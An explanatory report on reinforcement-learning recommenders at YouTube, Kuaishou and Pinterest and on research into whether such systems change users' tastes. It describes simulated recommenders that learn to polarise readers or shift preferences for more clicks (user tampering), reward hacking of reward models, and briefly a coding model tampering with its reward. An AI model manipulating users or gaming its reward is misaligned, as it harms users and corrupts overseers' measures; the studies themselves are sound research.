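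*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) restores several of the later ratios in a music recommender. This raised the estimated reward over a listening session, which suggests that the one-step shortcut misses some of the value of well-ordered recommendations. The estimates come from a public dataset rather than live listeners.

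The horizon sets a firmer limit, because rewards were counted over 4 to 10 hours and training did not directly reward turning someone into a heavier viewer the next month. The live tests ran for several days, so the engineers could have favoured slower effects when choosing among versions, as the outer loops in the previous section did. But the test groups were small, and in a typical test almost all of the training data came from users of the existing system. Until after launch, that data barely reflected a new version's effect on its own users.

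### The live tests

Chen and colleagues' main measure was view time, the total time that users spent watching videos.

| Change tested | Compared with | View time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data from partly random recommendations | Same amount of data without them | +0.07% | not given |
| Standard off-policy correction | Examples weighted by reward alone | no significant change | +0.53% |
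| Top-K correction, K = 16 | Standard off-policy correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| K = 1 | K = 16 | −0.66% | not given |
| K = 2 | K = 16 | −0.35% | not given |
| K = 8 | K = 16 | +0.15% | not given |
| Looser cap on importance weights | Usual cap | −0.52% | not given |

These effects cannot be added up to get a total gain, because the winning version in each successful test became the standard system, which served as the comparison for the next test and produced its training data. The third and fourth rows of the table show the difference this can make. They measure the same change in opposite directions, since setting $K$ to 1 turns the top-K correction back into the standard one. Introducing the correction produced a gain of 0.85%, but removing it later produced a loss of only 0.66%. Chance may explain part of that gap, and the two tests also used different logs.

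The top-K correction increased total watch time while reducing the number of videos viewed, so people watched about 1% longer per video. Chen and colleagues interpret the 0.53% rise in videos viewed in the earlier test as a sign of greater enjoyment. Neither measure can establish greater enjoyment, because people can watch more without being happier with what they watch, and the paper reports no survey of viewers.

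The standard correction produced the clearest change in the recommendations themselves, nearly tripling the share of nominations from outside the most-nominated videos. The method should have this effect if it removes the advantage of past exposure, even without influencing anyone's tastes.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that none of the published tests isolates the benefit of counting future rewards. The simulations leave out users' states, and no live test varied how far ahead the system counted rewards. YouTube could have trained a second version that counted only immediate rewards and compared the two versions' recommendations. Any difference would have come from counting later watching. This comparison would be close to the test of agency-like behaviour, but it would not show whether the later watching came from changed tastes or from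 better-timed suggestions.

### The "different state" dispute

Minmin Chen, the paper's first author, described the system at an AI conference in February 2019. The talk reached a wide public through The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), a profile of Caleb Cain, a young man who had spent years watching far-right videos. The newspaper called the system "a kind of long-term addiction machine" and quoted Chen as saying that YouTube could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. Chen also said the system was YouTube's most successful launch in two years and credited it with raising views across the site by nearly 1%.

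A YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company used reinforcement learning but disputed that it was the most successful launch. He told the newspaper that reinforcement learning was meant to make recommendations more accurate by countering a bias towards popular videos. In the *New Statesman* article *How YouTube's algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*, Ditum (2019) found Chen's remark dystopian and took it as a boast about changing viewers.

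"State" is a technical term in Chen's field. In her system, it is the list of numbers that summarises a user's history, and it changes whenever the user watches anything. Moving a user to a different state could mean no more than getting a football fan to try a chess video. But the numbers are meant to represent the user's interests, and the system is rewarded for what the user watches afterwards, so the remark is a claim about influence, though a far milder one than many readers took it to be.

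The spokesman's account fits the off-policy correction and its effect on less popular videos, but it omits the system's other aim, which Chen and colleagues say is to maximise each user's long-term satisfaction. The phrase "long-term addiction machine" also poorly describes a learner whose time horizon is at most 10 hours.

Cain's story is also weak evidence about this system. The newspaper dates his move to the right from late 2014 to November 2016, but if Chen's "two years" is accurate, the system launched after early 2017. In 2018, YouTube began recommending him the left-wing videos that helped change his mind again.

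In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) at Google modified the reward in the same REINFORCE recommender to broaden what people watched. They sorted videos into 10,000 topic clusters and quadrupled the reward when a user enjoyed a video from a cluster that user had not interacted with in the past week. In offline tests, this increased the share of recommendations that were both new to the user and welcome from 3.7% to 4.4%, while the standard measure of accuracy fell from 0.070 to 0.063.

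Chen and colleagues (2021) then ran a six-week live test on a platform with billions of users. The main measure of user enjoyment rose, the gain grew during the test, and people came back on more days. Simply making the recommendations more varied had no such benefit. They conclude that people value unexpected recommendations that suit them more than variety for its own sake.

A user who takes up chess because of this bonus has been influenced by a strategy that engineers chose and published. For training to produce manipulation, the system would have to find, without any bonus for it, that certain videos make people easier to keep watching, and recommend them for that reason. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes Google researchers' simulations of learned influence on users' interests, but the published live tests contain no example of it.

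### Evidence on extreme videos

Critics said YouTube's recommendations pulled ordinary viewers towards extremism, but early audits disagreed about whether they did. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study by Ribeiro and colleagues that followed nearly 6 million commenters across 349 channels. The study found that people who commented on milder fringe channels often went on to comment on "alt-right" ones. YouTube's recommendations linked the two kinds of channel, but the study found none that led directly from mainstream media to the alt-right. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), Ledwich and Zaitsev examined about 800 political channels in 2019 and found that YouTube favoured mainstream and neutral content.

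*Systematic review*, an overview of research on YouTube and problematic content, notes that early audits mostly ignored personalisation, often following random links from a starting video. Later researchers gave automated accounts a viewing history first. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 such accounts and reported that YouTube directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos, although the videos became only slightly more extreme along each chain of recommendations.

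Studies disagree even on the direction of any overall political slant. Brown and colleagues had real users click through recommendations by a fixed rule and found that the recommendations leaned centre-right for everyone. An audit with 360 bots, *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, found the opposite. Bots may also miss some of what shapes real recommendations. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) point out in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* that Google can use people's visits to news sites outside YouTube, which earlier audits had not considered.

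An audit of this kind records what YouTube offers, but not what the same person would have watched without its recommendations. To estimate the recommender's effect, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used the viewing histories of 125 Americans in a panel, 93 with far-right viewing habits and 32 centrists. For each user, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that user's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Of those three, one chose the top video in the sidebar, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video.

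The bots that followed YouTube's recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real users did. After adjustment for viewing history, the gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where one standard deviation is 0.08. Each far-right video in a person's history widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so the moderating effect was largest for the most extreme viewers. There was little difference for centrists. The bots' videos did not become noticeably more extreme over time.

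In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist's viewing. Far-right videos practically disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos. A few remained on the homepage even after 90 videos, and they faded more slowly for bots with a longer far-right history.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that YouTube pushes a passive viewer to extremes, but weaker evidence on whether it changes viewers' tastes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the gap between a person's choices and the bots' as the person's own preference, but years of earlier recommendations may have helped to form that preference, and a bot has no tastes to change. Their findings also apply only to the platform after 2019, because they ran the bots in early 2023, using desktop histories from October 2021 to December 2022. In 2019 YouTube altered its algorithm and claimed to have cut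 watch time on "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%, and nobody outside the company can now recreate the older version.

Liu and colleagues measured people's attitudes directly in four experiments with 8,883 participants. In the first three, people used a copy of the YouTube interface, watched a first video on gun control or the minimum wage, and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four real YouTube recommendations. One group got a balanced set, with two videos from each side, and the other got a slanted set, with three from the same side as the video just watched. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before and immediately afterwards.

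The slant changed what people watched, raising the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowering it among conservatives' choices by 12. Its effects on opinion were mostly too small to detect, although the experiments could pick up shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two exceptions came from the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. The fourth experiment gave people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Those whose videos grew steadily more extreme ended up with much the same opinions as those whose videos stayed at one level.

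The recommendations in the first three experiments came from YouTube's public data interface and were not personalised. Liu and colleagues made them more slanted than the real ones, so the results are also indirect evidence about older versions of the site, which may have been more one-sided. The average session lasted 23 minutes, so the experiments cannot rule out effects that build up over months. Nor can they rule out effects on a small, susceptible group. They also slanted the recommendations by a fixed rule that was the same for every viewer. A recommender trained on viewers' reactions could learn which videos work on which people, but researchers have mostly had to study that with simulated viewers.

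## Simulated users whose tastes a recommender can change

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a system rewarded for clicks can earn more of them by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict, instead of only showing them what they already like. He expected people with more extreme political views to be more predictable, so such a system could benefit from making its users more extreme. He believed that social media algorithms were already doing this, and that the consequences included a resurgence of fascism.

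For the argument to work, what people see must be able to change their tastes, and some tastes must bring the system more reward than others. Carroll and colleagues (2022) suggest that some tastes might do so because a platform has more content for some interests, and because strong interests may produce more engagement than lukewarm ones. The system must also take into account rewards far enough in the future to benefit from the change, either in its own training or through an outer loop. Russell's description of algorithms that maximise click-through doesn't specify how far ahead they look, and a myopic system would gain nothing from users who become more predictable later. Finally, the learner has to detect the effect among everything else that makes people click.

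### A two-night example

Suppose a feed shows a viewer one clip a night for two nights. At first, the viewer would watch a documentary for 6 minutes and a clip of people quarrelling for 3. Seeing one quarrel changes their taste, so that afterward they would watch a quarrel for 12 minutes and a documentary for only 2.

| Clips shown | First night | Second night | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary, documentary | 6 | 6 | 12 |
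| Documentary, quarrel | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Quarrel, documentary | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Quarrel, quarrel | 3 | 12 | 15 |

A myopic feed shows a documentary each night because a documentary earns 6 minutes that night and a quarrel earns 3. A feed that counts both nights equally shows a quarrel first, which loses 3 minutes that night but gains 6 the next. With a discount factor $\gamma$, quarrels earn more in total if $3 + 12\gamma > 6 + 6\gamma$, or $\gamma > 1/2$. If an engineer removed the effect on taste and retrained the feed, a quarrel would earn 3 minutes on either night and the feed would return to documentaries. The strategy therefore passes the test of agency-like behaviour.

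Real people are probably harder to move. Suppose a quarrel changes only one viewer in twenty, and the feed can identify those viewers afterwards. Showing it loses 3 minutes per viewer and then gains an average of 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 minutes a night, so the feed breaks even after ten more nights. A longer horizon can therefore make up for a weak influence, but the learner still has to detect the effect. If viewing times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, distinguishing a difference of 0.3 minutes from chance requires nearly 9,000 viewers in each of two groups. A large platform has that many, though matching clips to the tastes people already have may offer much bigger gains. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) makes the general point that the incentive depends on a system's power over people. It will often exist where influence is easy, and may vanish where people are too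 hard to change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, proved a version of the result about horizons. Their theorem covers a person who has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the original one after leaving it. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, influencing the person is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

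However, a short horizon still rewards clickbait that erodes users' trust. According to Carroll and colleagues (2024), avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

### Forecasting influence from old logs

Carroll and colleagues (2022) wanted companies to be able to predict, before releasing a recommender, how it would shift people's tastes. They tested their method on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate of a real person's tastes against the truth.

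In the simulation, each user's taste and each item is a direction on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at right angles and −1 for an item pointing the opposite way. At each step the recommender offers a mix of items, and the user picks one, favouring items that are common in the mix and close to their taste.

The user's taste then changes according to a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences. Users expect future feeds to look like the current one, and they lean towards tastes that would let them enjoy those feeds, while still giving weight to their current taste. If a feed is full of sport, some users will gradually become sports fans.

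The forecasting method has no access to this rule. It uses a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, which Carroll and colleagues trained on 7,500 logged sequences of ten steps each. The network estimates a user's current taste from what the user has been offered and has chosen. A fixed formula converts that estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network when the prediction differs from the logged choice. To forecast the effect of an unreleased recommender, the researchers let the recommender offer the next mix, draw a choice from the network's prediction, add both to the user's history and repeat. Averaging over many such histories gives the expected drift in taste.

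On held-out logs, the network estimated tastes almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rule. It also predicted well how tastes would drift under a random recommender that was not in the logs. But the method needs a formula for how people choose given their tastes, and nobody knows that formula for real people. In the simulation, a somewhat wrong formula did little damage, but a worse one led to worse results. Engineers would get some warning, because a wrong formula also predicts people's actual choices less well.

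### Penalising unfamiliar shifts

Carroll and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a myopic recommender ($\gamma = 0$) and a long-horizon one ($\gamma = 0.99$). The users' tastes began in a cluster around 130 degrees. The long-horizon recommender moved them far from there and concentrated them in one region of the circle. The myopic recommender had a similar but much weaker effect, so some of the drift did not require foresight.

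Carroll and colleagues judge whether a shift in taste is unwanted by comparing it with two *safe shifts*, which they trust not to be especially harmful. They treat large departures from these as suspect. One safe shift is that tastes stay as they were. The other is the *natural preference shift*, which is how tastes would have developed if the recommendations had been random. To penalise departures, they score each item a user picks by the user's current taste, the user's initial taste, and the taste the user would have had by then under random recommendations, and add the three scores with equal weight.

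| Recommender | Score by current taste | By initial taste | By taste under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Lengthening the horizon raised engagement by 31%, from 5.71 to 7.49. However, judged by users' initial preferences, the items they chose had slightly negative value. The penalty made that value positive, but it reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, to less than the plain myopic recommender achieved. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though a company that sells advertising would probably consider it large. The penalised recommender had by far the highest sum of the three scores, 16.05 against 6.33 without the penalty, as expected, because it was trained to maximise that sum.

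The recommenders in these results were trained directly on the simulated users. A company would more likely train on the forecasting network, to avoid experimenting on its customers. Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders this way, then tested them on the simulated users themselves. The penalised recommender had a total score of 15.52, close to the 15.15 the network had predicted. The unpenalised one scored 3.36, less than half the predicted 7.17.

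The network ranked the two recommenders correctly but greatly overrated the one that changed users' tastes most. Nearly all of the error came from the comparison with natural shifts, where the network estimated a score of 1.48 and the true score was −1.83. A long-horizon recommender produces user histories unlike those in the logs, and the network has little relevant data for such histories. Its forecasts are therefore more useful for comparing recommenders than for certifying that one of them is safe.

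### A recommender that polarises its readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied the political version of Russell's worry. In their opening example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob clicked because his friends appear in the photographs. A recommender has the same data on both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A causal model of recommendation therefore needs a variable for the user's hidden opinions, and what the user reads can change those opinions.

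This creates a path from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later clicks, and then to the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call *user tampering* "learnable" if the system could increase its reward by influencing opinions along this path. A system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This definition is nearly the same as the test of agency-like behaviour, applied only to the effect on users' preferences.

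They distinguish this from *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with the calculation of its own reward, roughly as Cursor's coding model did with its invalid commands. In user tampering, the system correctly counts real clicks, but it has changed the person who clicks. Several proposed remedies for reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity leaves no trace in what the system observes. A recommender can't meet that condition, because it works by detecting traces of people's interests.

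In their simulation, a recommender chooses 30 articles in a row for one reader, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The simulator represents the reader by three click probabilities, one for each type of source. A "strong left" reader begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and 10% for each of the others, and a "centrist" begins with 40% for centrist articles and 20% for each of the others. Whenever a left-wing reader sees a right-wing article, the simulator multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the resulting chance capped at 75%. Right-wing readers respond to left-wing articles in the same way. The recommender uses Q-learning with $\gamma = 0.999$ and observes only how many articles from each source it has shown and how many the reader has clicked.

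The learned policy for left-wing readers had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it showed centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the reader's leaning. During the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these readers seldom clicked. In the second half, it returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. The policy for right-wing readers followed the same pattern with left and right reversed.

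A rough calculation shows why this increases clicks. If a strong left reader's taste stayed the same, 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks. Suppose instead that the average factor is 1.1. Seven right-wing articles would get only 0.7 clicks, but they would raise the reader's click rate on left-wing articles to its ceiling. The other 23 articles, all left-wing, would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of nearly 18.

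Kasirzadeh and Evans do not report retraining the recommender without the polarising effect, which would have applied their definition directly. The centrist reader is a reasonable substitute, because the simulator does not polarise centrists, and the policy just gave this reader centrist articles. The three phases also appeared with left-wing and right-wing readers whose click probabilities were not used in training, so the recommender had not just memorised five individuals.

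Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommends ten articles at random and then sticks with the source that has done best. It earned about as many clicks as the learned policy. They find this troubling because training kept arriving at the polarising policy even though a less polarising one did nearly as well. But about three of the ten random articles come from the opposing side and also polarise the reader, so the comparison can't show how many clicks the polarisation gained.

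### How much the simulators assume

These experiments assume that recommendations can change people. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into their simulator by hand. They based it on a finding by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. They say their version is greatly simplified.

In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues (2022), users' tastes are represented as angles. Users choose more predictably if their tastes are near 80 degrees, and much more predictably near 270 degrees. The recommender gets more reward from predictable users, so it has an incentive to move tastes towards those two regions. With random recommendations, most users drifted towards 80 degrees, whereas the long-horizon recommender moved them to 270. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which reinforcement learning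 would act on this incentive, and that real settings may not be like this.

A feed full of unfamiliar content also has opposite effects in the two simulators, drawing users towards that content in one and driving them away from it in the other. A strategy learned on one set of users could therefore backfire on the other.

Dean and Morgenstern's model assumes that repeatedly recommending a mildly liked item strengthens the user's taste for it, so even a fixed rule soon brings ratings close to the maximum. They cite evidence that people also get bored by very similar recommendations, which would have the opposite effect. They propose instead aiming to keep the user's taste close to where it started. They show that a recommender can come close to this goal by mixing items whose effects on taste cancel out, if the catalogue is varied enough.

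The simulations show that ordinary learning algorithms can learn to change people when a strategy for doing so exists, even if nobody asks them to. However, Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately avoided deep Q-learning, the neural-network version that large recommenders would need, because it might have settled on a harmless policy and missed the polarising one that earned more reward. A recommender with millions of items and noisy data could miss it in the same way.

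Finding out whether feeds change real people's attitudes, and by how much, requires experiments on live platforms, such as the randomised test of X's feed. Chatbots are a different case because some have learned in simulations to target susceptible users.

### When influence counts as manipulation

The simulated users whose tastes ended up near 270 degrees were highly engaged with what they saw. Calling them victims of manipulation requires a standard from outside the simulator, and researchers disagree about what that standard should be.

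*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* lists four properties that a definition of manipulation might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Intent need not involve human-like thought. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) adopts a definition under which a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This would exclude accidental influence, such as the drift under random recommendations. The polarising policy is harder to classify because it was selected for its effect on readers, but once trained it only looks up which source has the highest estimated payoff.

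Whether manipulation must be covert is more controversial. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which concerns chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) rejects the covertness requirement, since people can be manipulated even when they know about it and understand how it works. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

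Ashton and Franklin also criticise the natural-shift baseline. The ideal in Carroll and colleagues (2022) was how a person's tastes would develop if they knew about all available content and had full control over that development. Random recommendations were a practical stand-in. Ashton and Franklin consider the reasoning promising but the execution poor. A random feed still influences users, and in the simulation it moved most of them to 80 degrees, which was attractive only because of how the simulator was built.

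Ashton and Franklin's main objection is that people welcome some changes in their tastes. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences, as when someone enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. If a recipe app changed his taste, the change would count as suspect under the natural-shift baseline, even though he wanted it. People also care how their tastes change. Many would accept a taste they had set out to acquire but resent the same taste if a company had instilled it. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict an item's effect and ask permission before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. They acknowledge that the system could first change what people want to become and then change their tastes with their consent, though nobody knows how easy that would be.

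Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain more formally why the problem is hard. In the two-night example, the viewer's original taste values two documentaries at 12 minutes and two quarrels at 6, while the new taste values the documentaries at 4 and the quarrels at 24. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation *normatively ambiguous*, because no policy is best according to every taste the person could come to have.

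In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them, which is roughly what a recommender trained by reinforcement learning does, gains from converting him if it shows him the material at least three times. Bob would never want to see the material before his conversion, but always would afterwards.

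The numbers alone aren't enough to decide who is right, because they could equally describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and comes to love playing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, and each one either allowed influence that seems objectionable or was too cautious to be practical. Judging everything by initial tastes protects the original Bob, but if he is already a believer when he starts using the system, it will keep him one and pull him back if he begins to doubt. Judging by natural shifts means giving up on helping people improve more than they would have alone. The most careful objective allows only policies that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as having no system, so in Bob's case the system may do nothing.

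The model cannot directly represent Ashton and Franklin's meta-preferences, because it scores what happens to Bob in each state of mind but not the change from one state to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring these changes too, as a way to represent personal autonomy and the legitimacy of influence.

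## Kuaishou's recommenders trained on live feedback and rewritten by AI agents

Kuaishou, a Chinese company whose short-video apps have about 400 million daily users, relies more directly on live feedback from users to improve its recommenders than YouTube did in 2019. One system learns from how long people watch the videos it chose for them, and another from the gifts that viewers send to live streamers. Kuaishou also uses AI agents that propose changes to its recommenders, write the code and test the results on users.

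### From predicted reactions to real ones

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the first system, Kuaishou's OneRec. It recommends videos with a single network built like a language model, whereas YouTube's learner only nominated videos for a separate model to rank. OneRec represents each video by three codes and generates the codes of the next video from the user's history.

The engineers trained the first version of OneRec by reinforcement learning against a *reward model*, a separate model that scores the recommender's proposals. A reward model can score videos that a user has never seen, but this training required so much computing power that they limited it to 1% of users. They also worried about reward hacking, since OneRec might learn to propose videos that the reward model overrates and real users don't enjoy.

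The second version can learn from real reactions instead. Because long videos collect more watch time than short ones, the engineers compare each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length. If someone watches a two-minute clip for at least as long as they watched 90% of their earlier clips of about that length, the viewing scores 0.9. In each batch of training data, the quarter of viewings with the highest scores earn a reward of +1, any video the user marks as disliked earns −1, and everything else earns 0.

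By then OneRec was serving a quarter of all traffic, so it could learn from reactions to its own choices. To test whether this mattered, the engineers trained two versions on about the same amount of data. The version that learned only from videos chosen by the older recommenders increased the time people spent in the main app by 0.165% compared with the first OneRec, but comments fell by 5.0% and the number of videos viewed by 0.9%. When the data included OneRec's own recommendations, time in the app rose by 0.227%, comments by 6.4% and videos viewed by 0.7%. Part of the difference may arise because Kuaishou's engineers treated the older recommenders' choices as if the current model had made them. YouTube's engineers had instead estimated how likely its own older recommenders were to show each video and corrected for it.

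### What direct feedback repairs

The engineers then ran a live comparison of three ways to train the new model. These are the changes on the main app relative to the first OneRec:

| Measure | Reward model | User feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Videos viewed | +0.505% | +0.647% | +0.647% |
| Likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% |
| Comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |
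| Videos forwarded | +12.024% | +0.803% | +5.270% |

The reward model combines several goals, while the feedback reward comes mostly from watch time. Training on each reward gave the best results on the measures that reward included, but the differences in app time are only a few hundredths of a percentage point, and the paper reports no confidence intervals.

The engineers argue that real feedback avoids reward hacking, but this comparison doesn't measure reward hacking. To detect it, they would have to check whether a reward model's scores rose during training while users' actual reactions stayed flat.

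Their argument is still partly right, because reward models can be badly wrong. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the online retailer JD.com in which a recommender proposed 50 products for each user and a reward model's scores were used to reorder them. Reordering moved the product that the user chose next up by only half a place on average. That product gained 11 places in the 42% of cases where the recommender had ranked it low, which implies that it lost seven or eight places in the rest. With 128 products, reordering was slightly harmful on average. Xu and colleagues blame the training logs, which contain reactions only to products that people were shown, so the reward model can favour popular items over the right one. A reward taken from a real viewing avoids this error because it uses the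 time the person was recorded watching.

But watch time is a proxy for what viewers want. A clip that keeps people watching by delaying a promised ending earns the same +1 as one they are glad they saw, unless they press dislike. Direct feedback removes the errors that come from predicting people's reactions, but a system can still earn more reward by changing the people who react. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering and distinguish it from reward tampering.

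OneRec-V2's training probably gives the model little incentive to change people's tastes over time. Each reward covers a single viewing, and the engineers acknowledge that the model does not directly optimise long-term value, though they plan to move towards that. The batch rule weakens the incentive further, because about a quarter of viewings count as successes however long people watch, so making everyone watch more would not raise the total reward. The model still has the full incentive to hold someone's attention in the moment, by whatever means.

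OneRec-V2 also reduced views of newly uploaded videos. In a small test group where it handled every request, those views fell by 45% on the main app and 37% on the lighter version, Kuaishou Lite. This could start a feedback loop without any strategy on the model's part. A new video that few people see collects few reactions, so the next round of training gives the model less evidence for recommending it. The engineers call the trend concerning. They had changed the network's design as well as its reward, so direct feedback may not be the cause.

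Pinterest ran a cleaner experiment, changing only the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System at Pinterest* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2025) used REINFORCE to choose the weights in a formula that ranks adverts by balancing expected revenue against the chance that the user clicks or buys. The system deliberately considered only immediate rewards ($\gamma = 0$). The reward uses predicted clicks and purchases, but the results below were measured on live users, relative to manual tuning.

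| Reward | Revenue | Click rate | Rate of clicks over 30 seconds | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue plus user value, weighted by type of campaign | −0.16% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |
| Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue plus clicks, same weights throughout | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |

A conversion is a purchase, sign-up or similar result that the advertiser wants. The revenue-only reward raised revenue slightly but reduced long clicks and conversions. The gain may be chance, since Yang and colleagues found the 0.16% fall in the first row statistically insignificant, but the loss of engagement is much larger. The system was myopic and made this trade without planning to change its users, so the designers' choice of reward is enough to explain it.

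### Gifts to live streamers

Viewers of Kuaishou's live streams can buy virtual gifts for streamers. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to increase the long-run value of each viewer-streamer pair. It uses the pair's history, including watch time, past gifts and how long ago they last interacted, to set a number that moves the streamer up or down in the viewer's feed.

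The system receives a reward of 1 for each click, sustained view, follow and gift. An algorithm related to Q-learning separately estimates the long-run reward for each of the four. The discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of about ten steps, where each step is one interaction between a particular viewer and a particular streamer. Ten such interactions could take weeks, whereas YouTube's system counted rewards over at most ten hours.

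Long gaps between interactions make training difficult. Kuaishou stores a limited history for each user, and Li and colleagues could match an interaction with the same pair's previous one only 47% of the time. They therefore trained another network to predict the pair's next state, so that the system could learn from every interaction, including the first. Gifts occur in only about one example in 10,000, so the network learns partly from the more common clicks and views that tend to precede them.

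Li and colleagues tested the system from July to October 2024 on the live-stream feed of Kwai, another of the company's apps. A random 20% of users, more than 20 million people, received its recommendations. Revenue rose by 38.64% compared with the ordinary ranking model, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%. Without the network that predicts the next state, the gain was 15.21%. The method Li and colleagues name would produce intervals centred on the estimates, but the reported intervals are not, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Even a 13% gain would be far above the gains of under 1% typical of live tests on recommenders.

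The number of people who sent gifts in a given week rose by only 5.37%. If nearly all the revenue came from gifts, the average giver spent about 32% more. The reward counted every gift as 1, whatever its price, so training did not directly favour expensive gifts. People may have given more often, or given more as they grew attached to a streamer, or a few heavy spenders may account for most of the increase. The published figures don't separate these possibilities.

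Li and colleagues also did not measure whether viewers regretted their spending, could afford it or felt better for it. Their measures of "user satisfaction" are session length, watch time and click rate. A viewer who spent rent money on gifts would raise revenue and might well raise all three measures.

The incentive here is explicit, because the designers set out to move people from clicking to following to giving. The system may have succeeded by strengthening viewers' attachments over many interactions, or simply by finding streamers they already wanted to support. Testing a live version that ignored future rewards would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues varied the discount factor only in a simulator they built from a dataset that contains no gifts. When they applied the method to Kuaishou's short-video feed, with watch time instead of gifts as the target,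 average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

### Agents that run the experiments

Engineers chose the rewards and designed the tests in all of these cases. *AgentX* (2026) describes how Kuaishou has handed much of that work to agents based on large language models. A/B test results serve as the agents' reward, in the sense that they determine which changes are kept and which lessons the agents carry into the next round.

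A brainstorming agent collects evidence from past experiments, technical documentation, user data and research papers, and ranks its proposals. Engineers approve, revise, defer or reject those on its shortlist. A developing agent then writes the code. It has to look up each data field before using it, because earlier versions invented plausible names for fields that didn't exist, and it puts new behaviour behind a switch that is off by default. An evaluation agent assigns users to the test, introduces the change gradually and decides whether to keep it, extend the test or discard it. It also records why changes failed, so later proposals can avoid the same mistakes.

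Another component rewrites the agents' instructions. It diagnoses errors in records of their past work and drafts a revision, and the agents then redo a set of tasks under both the old and new instructions. The revision takes effect only if it scores better. Over five rounds, this raised the brainstorming agent's score from 75% to 98%, though another AI agent did the scoring.

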